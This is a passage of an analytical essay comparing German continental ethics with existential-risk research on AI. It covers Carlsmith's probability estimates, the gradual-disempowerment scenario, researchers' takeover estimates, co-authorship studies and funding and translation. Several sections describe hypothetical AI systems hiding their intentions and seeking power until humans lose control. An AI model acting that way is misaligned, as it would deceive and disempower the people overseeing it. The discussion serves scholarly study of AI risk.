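Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of the six steps in his version of the argument, assuming that the earlier steps hold. He gave 65 per cent to such systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80 per cent to strong incentives to build them, and 40 per cent to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He gave 65 per cent to some of the unsafe systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40 per cent to this power-seeking growing until humanity had lost all power, and 95 per cent to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of about 5 per cent, which he had raised to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

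Assigning each step a probability of 80 per cent gives an overall probability of 26 per cent, while assigning each step 50 per cent gives less than 2 per cent. Moderate disagreement about the steps therefore produces large disagreement about the overall probability. The calculation is more useful for showing where two people disagree than for its result.

### Why the deaths of people now alive are enough

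Angela Müller and Spielkamp are right that many people in the field count future lives, but the argument about AI does not depend on doing so. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly because he and many of his readers can expect to be alive then.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the British mathematician Tim Gowers writes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He counts only the eight billion or so people alive today.

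Gowers still adds up lives, which many in the continental tradition would resist, but the case can also be made by looking at a single person. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying that way. A forty-year-old in Germany has a less than 3 per cent chance of dying within ten years from all other causes together. A state that must protect each citizen's life would have to take such a danger seriously without comparing totals.

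This argument depends on the probability of catastrophe being fairly high. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000, whereas malaria kills about 600,000 people every year. The case for putting AI first would then have to rest on future generations, so the dispute over longtermism matters less if catastrophe is more probable.

### Gradual disempowerment

So far the argument has been about AI systems that seize power, perhaps after hiding their intentions for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever rebelled. Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague led the group that wrote it.

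The argument starts with the question of why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A café's customers can pay for coffee mostly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, around 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this money will by default stop going to workers.

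Companies that keep humans in charge would lose to competitors that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the trend. In a milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide anything important. In a harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this and stress that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

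This scenario is a more concrete version of the "whimper" from Bostrom's 2002 paper, and it is the part of existential risk research that comes closest to continental concerns. In the scenario from Kulveit's Prague group, as in the Ethics Council's Austrian example and Grunwald's warning about automation bias, the harm comes from many reasonable decisions inside ordinary institutions. Mühlhoff's advice to look for structures would suit the group well, and his doubts about machines that act on their own would not count against its scenario.

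The Council's method can also be applied to the gradual scenario, because that scenario takes place in offices with staff and clients. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have already lost, and technology assessors know how to do this.

The two sides still differ over present institutions. Kulveit and colleagues describe these as fairly well aligned with what people want, though they say in a footnote that they are not judging whether the institutions are just. A critical theorist would ask whose wishes the institutions satisfy, since many people have little influence to lose. The two sides would also have different objections to a future in which people are comfortable but powerless. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential, while the Council would object that people had lost authorship of their own lives.

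*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Politics could also interrupt the process. Many states that live on oil revenue neglect their citizens, which supports the argument made by Kulveit's group. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. Voters who act while institutions still depend on them may be able to secure a share of the wealth and a say in how AI is used. Norway's example may not apply to AI, however, because AI might replace voters, officials and soldiers, which oil could not do.

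### What people in the field now believe

In November 2026 Christiano gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He means that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his figure is for a takeover, not for extinction.

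He told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next twelve months is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his judgement that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September, after a colleague had resigned in protest, that his personal estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10 per cent, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He considers the risk from current models low, but worries about a superintelligence that could emerge once AI systems improve themselves. According to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, he said that Anthropic had not yet found a way to align one.

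Others think the risk is higher. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They also quote Hinton's estimates of 10 per cent within twenty years and, separately, more than 50 per cent. AI researchers as a whole have been less alarmed. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

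These figures refer to different events over different periods, so an average of them would mean little. People who already fear AI are also more likely to join the field. The software engineer Jake Gold makes a more basic objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), that most listeners take a scientist's "10 per cent" for an expert measurement, although no one has a record of predicting such events correctly. He is right that the numbers sound more precise than they are, but the same lack of a track record makes it hard to defend a confident estimate close to zero.

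For years Gowers worried about climate change and gave little thought to AI. In 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, because he did not know how worried he should be about AI and wanted more people to think about it seriously.

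## What citations and co-authorship show

Scholars who take up a question from outside their field, as Gowers did with AI risk, usually cite authors they had never cited before, and some find new co-authors. Two recent studies looked for such citations and co-authorships across the related divide between AI ethics and AI safety.

### Who writes with whom

In a study released in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in the ethics, fairness or security of AI. They searched the papers for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias" and "human dignity". They found at least one keyword in 11,831 papers. They then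 used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither ethics nor safety, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Keywords alone would have been too imprecise. In a test on 225 papers sorted in advance, they caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but they also produced many false positives. The language model did better. Two people each checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

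The same keywords determined which camp a paper belonged to. Papers with only safety keywords counted as safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609). Each author's label was based in the same way on all their papers combined. The labels therefore reflect vocabulary rather than opinion. A philosopher who attacked all talk of existential risk in the name of human dignity would count as mixed because they had used a keyword from each list.

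Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and measured homophily, the share of links between members of the same group.

Suppose a network has ten links. Five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links stay within a camp, so homophily is 80 per cent. The figure for each camp is lower because the two links between the camps count only once in the total but are included in both camps' figures. Five of the seven links involving safety researchers (71 per cent) stay within safety, and three of the five involving ethics researchers (60 per cent) stay within ethics.

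In the co-authorship network, 83.1 per cent of links joined two researchers from the same camp. Of the links that included a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were between two safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, only about half of the links would have stayed within one, so the separation is large.

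The divide may be slightly smaller than it looks, because just over half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) count as mixed. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link joins safety and ethics researchers in one of the three ways in the example, with no separate category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left mixed authors out of this calculation or to have assigned each one to a camp. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent figure excludes the people most likely to work with both sides.

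They also drew a network of papers, in which a link joins two papers that share an author. Someone who writes a safety paper with one team and an ethics paper with another connects the two papers, even if the teams never meet. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2 per cent. For safety papers alone it was only 46.5 per cent, which means they were linked to ethics papers slightly more often than to other safety papers.

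### How fragile the contact is

According to the study's abstract, about 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps, a figure repeated in the version published in July 2026. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1 per cent of these chains passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors.

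The concentration is real and makes the contact sound fragile, but very little of it comes from the divide between ethics and safety. For comparison, Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and assigned the camp labels at random, and the best-connected 5 per cent still carried 86.4 per cent of the chains.

The distances between researchers also suggest a smaller divide than the homophily figure does. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are at least as far from one another as they are from safety researchers, perhaps because their field covers topics as different as hiring software and hate speech.

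Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the two camps work on overlapping topics but not together. Their data can't settle this, because low co-authorship could result from deep disagreement as well as from separate conferences and funders. Two people who think each other's question is confused are unlikely to write a paper together, however often they meet.

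### What the papers say about the other side

The second study addresses the question more directly because it looked at what researchers write about the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first published it in March 2026, covering 3,550 papers, and revised it in October to cover 3,555. They scored papers on engagement and on integration, meaning how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields. Together, the two scores give four ways of treating the other field. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

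| Treatment of the other field | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention the other field. Safety researchers mention ethics more often, but usually in passing. Ethics researchers are more than four times as likely as safety researchers to reject the other field's entire framing of the problem.

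Most conference papers solve one narrow problem, so the 95.4 per cent of papers that fall under disengagement shouldn't all be attributed to hostility or ignorance. Someone who builds a better filter for hate speech has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. It is hard to tell how unusual this figure is without the same figure for two fields that nobody thinks are estranged, such as heart surgery and medical ethics.

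The few papers that engage with the other field tend to do so on values and governance, which are also the continental tradition's main subjects, and much less on engineering. About 30 per cent of these 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers on moral reasoning typically start from a method used in safety research, such as training a model on human preferences, and discuss whose preferences the model should learn. None of the bridging papers deals with making systems robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

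Disagreement about catastrophe also brings researchers into contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 44 per cent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discuss how to anticipate catastrophes and whether researchers are framing them properly, compared with 21 per cent of papers that merely set the two fields side by side. Some researchers evidently argue with the other side about extinction when they think it worthwhile.

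A language model classified the stance of these papers each time one of them discussed a risk or a remedy, and nobody checked its judgements independently. Across 1,254 judgements, the papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71 per cent, accepted it with conditions in 26 per cent and rejected it in 1.4 per cent. These figures may overstate agreement between the fields, because they include endorsements of risks that a paper's own field already takes seriously.

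Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding, lobbying and the social life of each community may be the main causes of confrontation, but they left these out of their analysis, along with rival philosophies such as longtermism. They measured the lack of engagement between ethics and safety more closely than co-authorship alone would allow, but did not try to explain it.

### Why these figures do not settle the continental question

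Both studies compare ethics with safety, whatever country or school the authors come from, so neither measures how often continental ethicists and existential risk researchers read each other. Because Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics keywords includes "human dignity", a Kantian in Munich who spoke at one of the twelve conferences would be grouped with a fairness researcher in Atlanta.

Most Kantians don't co-author. Philosophers and theologians in Germany usually write their books, chapters and journal articles alone. Anders and Jonas wrote their main works alone, as Bostrom did *Superintelligence*. A co-authorship network of these works would show all three as isolated points even if each had spent years studying the others. Counting co-authors is useful for studying computer scientists, who mostly publish in teams, but we would learn almost nothing about these writers from it.

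Citations would be a better measure than co-authorship, because a person writing alone still has to name sources. But the large citation databases cover books poorly, especially German ones, so someone would have to collect many of the reference lists by hand. They would also have to read the citing passages, because a book that cites Bostrom once in a list of eccentric futurists adds as much to a count of citing works as a book that spends a chapter on his argument.

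By Hecker's rough estimate in 2018, political scientists had barely discussed the theories of existential risk researchers. The exceptions were two references by international relations scholars writing about the Anthropocene, the idea that humans now shape the whole planet. Hecker thought the same was true of most other humanities and social sciences. Existential risk researchers borrowed methods from many disciplines, but hardly anyone outside the field used their work. Hecker was writing before ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction, so the number of references must be higher now.

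### One reference list

The full 2023 Opinion of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) ends with a list of about 360 works, slightly more than half of them in English. As a small test that anyone can repeat, the table gives the number of works listed under each of nine names, five from the continental tradition and four from existential risk research.

| Name | Tradition | Works in the list |
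|---|---|---|
| Armin Grunwald | Continental | 5 |
| Jürgen Habermas | Continental | 1 |
| Günther Anders | Continental | 0 |
| Martin Heidegger | Continental | 0 |
| Hans Jonas | Continental | 0 |
| Nick Bostrom | Existential risk | 0 |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | 0 |
| Stuart Russell | Existential risk | 0 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Existential risk | 0 |

The four zeros for existential risk research are unsurprising, since the Council had decided to leave superintelligence aside. Still, it wrote roughly 400 pages on humans and machines without needing to cite any of these authors, even to disagree with them.

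The Council cites plenty of English-language philosophy, including John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, two well-known American sceptics about thinking machines. It also cites American research on bias, such as Virginia Eubanks's book on how automated systems treat the poor. Language therefore does not explain the lack of engagement with existential risk research, since the Council's members were reading American work on AI ethics and the philosophy of mind.

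I would not have predicted the zeros for Jonas, Anders and Heidegger, though.

The Council devotes a subchapter to responsibility, the subject of Jonas's most famous book, but does not cite him. If the older critique of technology influenced the Opinion, it probably did so through technology assessment. Grunwald's five works are the only strong link in the reference list, and he was a member of the Council when it wrote the Opinion.

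One reference list can't represent a tradition, because what a text cites depends largely on its subject. A committee that writes about hospitals, schools, social media and welfare offices will mostly cite work on those subjects. Julian Müller's short essay on longtermism cites both Bostrom and Ord.

### Hecker and the question of novelty

A few works try to connect the two literatures. One, by Hecker, starts from a belief common among existential risk researchers that they are nearly alone in their concerns. In 2009, for instance, Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper on existential risks "in recent years". The count is fairer than it first sounds because it covers only recent work, but a reader who relied on it would miss Anders and Jonas.

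Hecker argues that existential risk research looks new only by its own practical standards. Little had been written on how to rank and reduce threats to humanity, but Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had examined what modern technology does to human value and to people's ability to act decades earlier. In Hecker's view, existential risk researchers try to set such questions aside but can't avoid them, most clearly when they write about AI. In the last chapter, Hecker asks whether the belief in a coming "singularity", when machines would advance beyond human understanding, rests on faith.

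Hecker thinks the language and methods of existential risk research do contain something new, and that reading it gives people a reason to return to older authors such as Anders. This seems right, because Anders had no way to estimate the probability of a disaster and didn't look for one, and Bostrom's framework does little to explain why people who know the danger fail to feel it.

Casper Sylvest and Duncan Bell, who both study politics and international relations, examined Hecker's doctoral thesis. Doctoral theses seldom receive published replies, and existential risk researchers had no particular reason to look for this one in a politics department, even though their Cambridge centre was part of the same university. Interest in Anders has recently revived, but that isn't evidence that anyone got the idea from Hecker.

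### Schuster and Woods on the word "existential"

Schuster and Woods are less conciliatory. They open *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of *Calamity Theory*, by claiming that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. Existential risk researchers use the word for anything that endangers all of human existence. For philosophers from Kierkegaard to Simone de Beauvoir, it refers to what it is like to live as a particular person who has a body, depends on others and will die.

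If the complaint is only about the word "existential", it is not very strong. The word has an ordinary English meaning, "to do with existence", and Bostrom defined his term carefully enough for readers to know what he meant, so he didn't have to discuss the word's other senses.

Schuster and Woods point out that philosophers of existence were already thinking about extinction in the nineteenth century. Kierkegaard opened *Fear and Trembling* (1843) by imagining generations that follow one another like leaves in a forest, with nothing to save them from oblivion. Thirty years later, Nietzsche told a fable about clever animals on a distant star who invented knowledge and soon died because the star grew cold. Both asked how a person should live given that nothing lasts, and neither concluded that humanity should try to last for ever.

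The two sides differ over whether humans should try to overcome their limits. Schuster and Woods write that Bostrom at first resembles an existentialist, because he is anxious about death and examines it from every side. But he treats mortality as a problem for technology to solve by making people posthuman. Existentialists think life gets much of its meaning from being fragile and finite, so a being without these limits would have lost something that matters. Leo XIV and Jonas defend human limits for other reasons, but they and the existentialists would all find Bostrom's hopes strange.

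The disagreement is more about the future Bostrom wants than the disaster he fears. Someone who calmly accepts their own death can still want to prevent a war or a rogue AI from killing everyone, so arguments against living for ever don't undermine the case for safety research.

Schuster and Woods also hold that reducing existential risk makes sense only where people confront concrete suffering, for example from racism, colonialism or poverty. They argue that care, cooperation and technologies that help people live together have made recent disasters, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, survivable. But some preparation for a pandemic has to happen before anyone is ill. Scientists worked for years on the methods behind the COVID-19 vaccines before COVID-19 existed. A rule of acting only on present suffering would have made that work harder to justify.

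Judging by *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, neither the book nor its argument about the word has become a standard reference in the debate about AI.

### Rereading Jonas after the extinction warnings

The warnings about extinction from AI also give people a new reason to read Jonas, because they raise the question of why humanity should continue at all, which he had tried to answer. Analytic philosophers have also taken up this question recently. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value now depends on others living after them. For example, a scientist might see little point in seeking a cure for cancer if humanity were about to die out. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself and that this gives people a reason to preserve it.

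Jonas's answer differs from both. As far as we know, only humans can take responsibility, so their first responsibility is to ensure that beings capable of it continue to exist. He thinks each generation burdens the next with the duty to live in a truly human way, which the next must be able to carry out. He doesn't see life as a gift to the unborn, so the duty to ensure that humans continue to exist doesn't depend on how happy future people will be.

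This gives Jonas a clear advantage, because people can accept that there should be people in the year 3000 without estimating how happy they will be. His example of parents and children also explains how people come to feel such a duty. They learn responsibility by looking after a particular person, and general discussions of "future generations" rarely move them as much.

But his argument has trouble answering a pessimist who thinks future lives would contain far more misery than joy. Jonas holds that a world with purposes is better than one without, but the pessimist has no reason to agree if suffering is what matters most in that world. To answer, Jonas would have to claim that human life is good on balance, which he had hoped to avoid.

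## Money, posts, venues and language

Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* at 76, three years after retiring from the New School in New York, so he did not have to persuade anyone to fund his inquiry into why humanity should continue. Younger scholars need a salary, somewhere to publish, and readers who know their language. According to the social explanation for the lack of engagement, the two traditions get these from such different places that their members would seldom meet even if they agreed about a great deal.

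### Private donors and AI companies

Existential risk research has depended heavily on a few people who made fortunes in technology. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2018 it awarded Bostrom's institute in Oxford up to £13.4 million over three years. It gave Russell's centre in Berkeley about $5.6 million in 2016 and another $11.4 million in 2021.

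Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. His donations funded about $51 million of grants in 2024, many of them for work on AI risk. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that in 2015 used $10 million from Elon Musk to start one of the first grant programmes for AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

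Some of these donors have also financed AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. AI companies now employ many safety researchers. A philosopher who worries about superintelligence can therefore move from a grant to a non-profit and then to a company without having to convince a philosophy department that the subject matters. Critics say the donors bought the field's agenda, but the donors' money at least let people work full time on a question for which few departments would have hired anyone.

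### Ministries, foundations and churches

The continental tradition depends mainly on public money. In 2017 the German research ministry promised up to €50 million over five years for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. The institute studies digital society and is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, a Berlin-born computer scientist who became one of AI's best-known critics. Bavaria set up its own institute for digital transformation in 2018, with Nida-Rümelin among the directors. The Volkswagen Foundation, which is independent of the carmaker, has funded research on AI and society. The research ministry also funds CAPAS, the Heidelberg centre whose website carried the objection to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The churches support their academies, partly from church taxes that bring in about €12 billion a year.

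The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) costs very little. According to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the Bundestag set aside €2 million for it in 2025, and members receive €500 per session. Bostrom's institute could draw more than twice the Council's budget from one donor in a typical year of its 2018 award. This comparison understates the Council's resources, because most members already have a salary from a university or hospital.

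German research is well funded overall. The German Research Foundation alone distributes more than €3 billion a year across all subjects. But panels of professors assess applications by discipline, and existential risk isn't one. A proposal on extinction from AI would compete with the best work in philosophy or computer science, before reviewers who may never have considered the question. An American donor can fund such work on personal conviction alone, which makes it easier to start a new field, but also to keep funding one that doesn't deserve it.

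### Facebook's money in Munich

One German institute does not fit this pattern. In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, led by the business ethicist Christoph Lütge. This was less than a year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and many people suspected that Facebook was buying goodwill. The university replied that the institute would be independent.

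Money from technology companies is not enough to lead ethicists to study human extinction. Facebook funded the institute in Munich, which has mostly worked on subjects the Ethics Council would recognise as its own, such as self-driving cars and AI in medicine. Moskovitz's fortune, which has supported research on existential risk, also came largely from Facebook shares. Facebook needed respectable answers to complaints about its products, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to do as much good as possible and had come to believe that AI might be extremely dangerous. The donors' beliefs mattered more than the source of their money, so funding isn't a purely social cause of the divide.

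### Chairs and fellowships

A German scholar who wants a permanent post usually writes a doctoral thesis, then a second, larger one, the *Habilitation*, and applies for a chair. The law generally lets universities employ someone on fixed-term contracts for six years before the doctorate and six years after it, so people who don't get a chair in time often have to leave. Armin Nassehi, a sociologist on the German Ethics Council, followed this route successfully. According to the Council's *Armin Nassehi*, he worked as a research associate in Münster from 1985 and completed his doctorate there in 1992 and his second thesis in 1994.

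Leading professors then join public commissions. Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist, chaired the Ethics Council from 2012 to 2016. Academia Europaea's *Christiane Woopen* also lists her as chair of the European Group on Ethics in 2017 and co-chair of the German government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018. These posts give ethicists direct access to lawmakers, which many people in AI safety would like to have.

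An interest in superintelligence has been of little use to scholars seeking a doctorate, an academic post or a seat on a political commission. Young scholars depend on older professors, who examine their theses and sit on appointment committees. Politicians choose commission members partly for having judgement that other people trust. Scholars who devote their early careers to a danger that colleagues regard as science fiction take a considerable risk.

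People have become leading figures in existential risk research without academic qualifications. Yudkowsky never attended high school or university, and Olah left university without a degree. Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy, wrote his report on power-seeking AI as an employee of Open Philanthropy and moved to Anthropic in 2025. Christiano left OpenAI to found a non-profit and then joined the US government's AI safety institute. Newcomers can try the field through fellowships lasting a few months.

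An existential risk researcher who depends on one of a few donors has a reason not to question the importance of the subject. Some people have questioned it anyway. Thorstad, for example, developed part of his criticism at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund.

The two kinds of career also came into conflict inside Oxford. According to the closing statement from Bostrom's institute, in 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute had a generous donor, worked in English and belonged to one of the world's leading analytic faculties, but these advantages were not enough to make it welcome at the university.

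### The Ethics Council's members in 2026

The Ethics Council had 23 members in July 2026, listed in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief 01/26* (2026). Five were theologians (four Christian and one Muslim), four were jurists and one was a computer scientist. The other thirteen included doctors, economists, sociologists, a nursing scholar and the head of a cancer patients' association.

Aldo Faisal, the council's computer scientist, described himself in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2024) as the first member of his profession ever appointed to it. He complained that society tends to react to AI when it should help shape it. Two other members who had long worked on digital technology have left. Grunwald resigned in February 2025, and Judith Simon's term ended on 30 June 2026, with her successor still to be named.

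The law explains much of this composition. It calls for members from science, medicine, theology, philosophy, ethics, the social sciences, economics and law, and directs the Council to focus above all on the life sciences. The government and the Bundestag each nominate half of the members. Sigrid Graumann, who served on the Council for eight years, says in Evangelische Hochschule Bochum's *"Bei Science-Fiction-Debatten habe ich mich geweigert"* (2024) that those who nominate members often fail to agree on what expertise the Council needs, and that it always has too many jurists for her taste.

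The title of that interview refers to her refusal to join in "science fiction debates", by which she meant debates about breeding especially musical or athletic people through gene editing. She did not mention AI, but her reason was the same as Nordmann's, that far-fetched scenarios distract people from the ethical questions a technology actually raises. A colleague who proposed superintelligence as a topic would probably have got the same response.

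Nobody seems to have got that far. In January 2025 the Council's members publicly debated five topics for their new term: long-term care, neurotechnology, pregnancy, the state's role in regulating people's lives, and the end of life. They chose long-term care and neurotechnology. Faisal, the Council's only computer scientist, now leads the neurotechnology working group, so he has been spending much of his time on devices that read signals from the brain.

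The shortage of Council members who follow AI research closely probably explains this better than the number of theologians does. The number of theologians is a poor explanation because the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* took the possibility of extinction more seriously than the Council had. A member who has watched AI agents complete a day's programming can tell colleagues that the subject has changed since 2023, but the Council has few members likely to do so.

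### Edited volumes and forums

German ethicists publish many of their most ambitious works as monographs, and much of the rest as chapters in edited volumes. A volume can easily take two years from invitation to publication, and its contributors may never read one another's drafts. Existential risk researchers post much of their work on websites such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where an author can receive a dozen objections to an argument on the day it is posted.

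Because the two groups publish in different places, each has trouble finding the other's work. A member of an ethics commission would struggle to tell which of many thousands of forum posts deserve attention, and might look careless for citing one. Forum users rarely order a German edited volume from a library, and most couldn't read it. Publications that help a career in one group also count for little in the other. An appointment committee in Tübingen gives little credit for a popular forum post, and an AI company in San Francisco is unlikely to hire someone because they wrote a chapter on Kant.

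Publication speed matters more in AI than in most of philosophy. A chapter about chatbots written in 2024 may describe systems that hardly anyone uses by the time it comes out in 2026. Forum authors publish faster, but they tend to respond to their friends' recent posts and can easily miss a book from 1979.

The most important books were sold in ordinary bookshops, so different venues can't fully explain the lack of engagement. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, and a German translation soon followed.

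### When the books were translated

| Work | Original | Translation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, volume 1 | German, 1956 | English, 2025 | 69 |
| Jonas, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* | German, 1979 | English, 1984 | 5 |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | English, 2014 | German, 2014 | 0 |
| MacAskill, *Doing Good Better* | English, 2015 | German, 2016 | 1 |
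| MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* | English, 2022 | German, 2023 | 1 |

People who read only English could easily have missed Anders's main work, the book in which he explains the Promethean gap, because it did not appear in full in English until almost seventy years after the German original. Some of his shorter texts on the bomb and his letters to Eatherly came out in English in the 1950s and 1960s.

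The language barrier is no excuse for overlooking Jonas. He set out his argument about the changed reach of human action in an English essay in 1973, six years before his book appeared in German. The English version of the book came out in 1984, eighteen years before Bostrom defined existential risk. Jonas had also taught in New York for two decades, so he was not an obscure foreign scholar.

Language explains even less about German neglect of Bostrom. Suhrkamp, the publisher of Adorno and Habermas, released a German translation of his book within months of the original. The Ethics Council's members cited many English works in 2023, so they could have read it in either language.

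### The search for a German "longtermism"

In 2022 Konstantin Pilz, who was translating texts by effective altruists into German, offered €50 on the Effective Altruism Forum for the best translation of "longtermism". Another user promised up to €200 more for especially good ideas. Suggestions in the thread, *"Longtermismus" (longtermism eingedeutscht)*, included *Langzeitismus*, *Zukunftismus* and *Nachhaltigkeit*, the ordinary German word for sustainability. One contributor reported that a German grandmother favoured *Langfristigkeit*, roughly "long-term character".

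Another contributor pointed out that German philosophers had been writing about the subject for decades under the name *Zukunftsethik*, the ethics of the future. The contributor recommended Jonas and Dieter Birnbacher, but admitted to having read none of their books. Birnbacher published a utilitarian theory of duties to future generations in 1988 and used the word *Langzeitverantwortung*, "long-term responsibility".

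A commenter who had read Jonas at school replied that more people should know him, but that his term would not fit. Jonas defended a particular moral theory close to Kant's, and his "ecological imperative" lacked what the commenter called "the optimising mindset". Longtermists want future lives to be as good as possible, while Jonas wanted to make sure people could go on living genuinely human lives. Birnbacher's term had the opposite drawback, because people might think from it that all longtermists were utilitarians.

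The commenter was right that Jonas meant something different. His imperative sets a condition that every action must meet, but does not require the action to produce the best possible future. A better translation could not have removed this difference. The thread is therefore a small piece of evidence against the social explanation, because people who shared a language and were offered money for success looked at the German tradition and found that it meant something else.

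Pilz later asked 32 people, recruited online, which term they preferred (*Germans' opinions on translations of "longtermism"*, 2022). Most were content with the English word, although *Zukunftsschutz* ("protection of the future") did slightly better. Such a small online sample is weak evidence of what Germans in general would prefer.

*Translating EA online content*, an account of the translation project, also shows how longtermism first reached many German readers. A German web search for "longtermism" at the time turned up two articles in major newspapers that presented the idea as unrealistic and possibly dangerous, and no introduction by anyone who held the view. The account recommends using familiar examples and connecting the idea to local thought. It also warns that imported ideas may displace ones that people would otherwise have developed for themselves.

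Open Philanthropy has paid for translation. In its call for translators, *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* asks applicants for at least 20 hours a week over six months or more. According to Longterm Wiki's *Effektiv Spenden — German Translation of The Life You Can Save*, Open Philanthropy also gave €26,000 in August 2022 for a German edition of Peter Singer's book about global poverty. The grant came from a budget for growing the community working on global catastrophic risks, so the donors evidently hoped that some of the book's readers would become interested in those risks too. This kind of funding brings English-language ideas to German readers, but it does nothing to bring German-language writers such as Anders to English-speaking readers.

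### Four scholars who cross

If money, posts and language kept the two traditions apart, people who overcame those barriers should be able to move between them. Thomas Metzinger, Vincent Müller, Leonard Dung and Émile Torres have all worked in both the German university system and the debate about existential risk.

In 2015 Metzinger, a philosopher of mind who held a chair in Mainz, co-wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* ("Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks") with five members of the effective altruist circle. The Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Basel, published it in German. The paper covers job losses, superintelligence and the possibility that machines might one day suffer. It gave German readers a serious introduction to the subject seven years before Pilz began translating.

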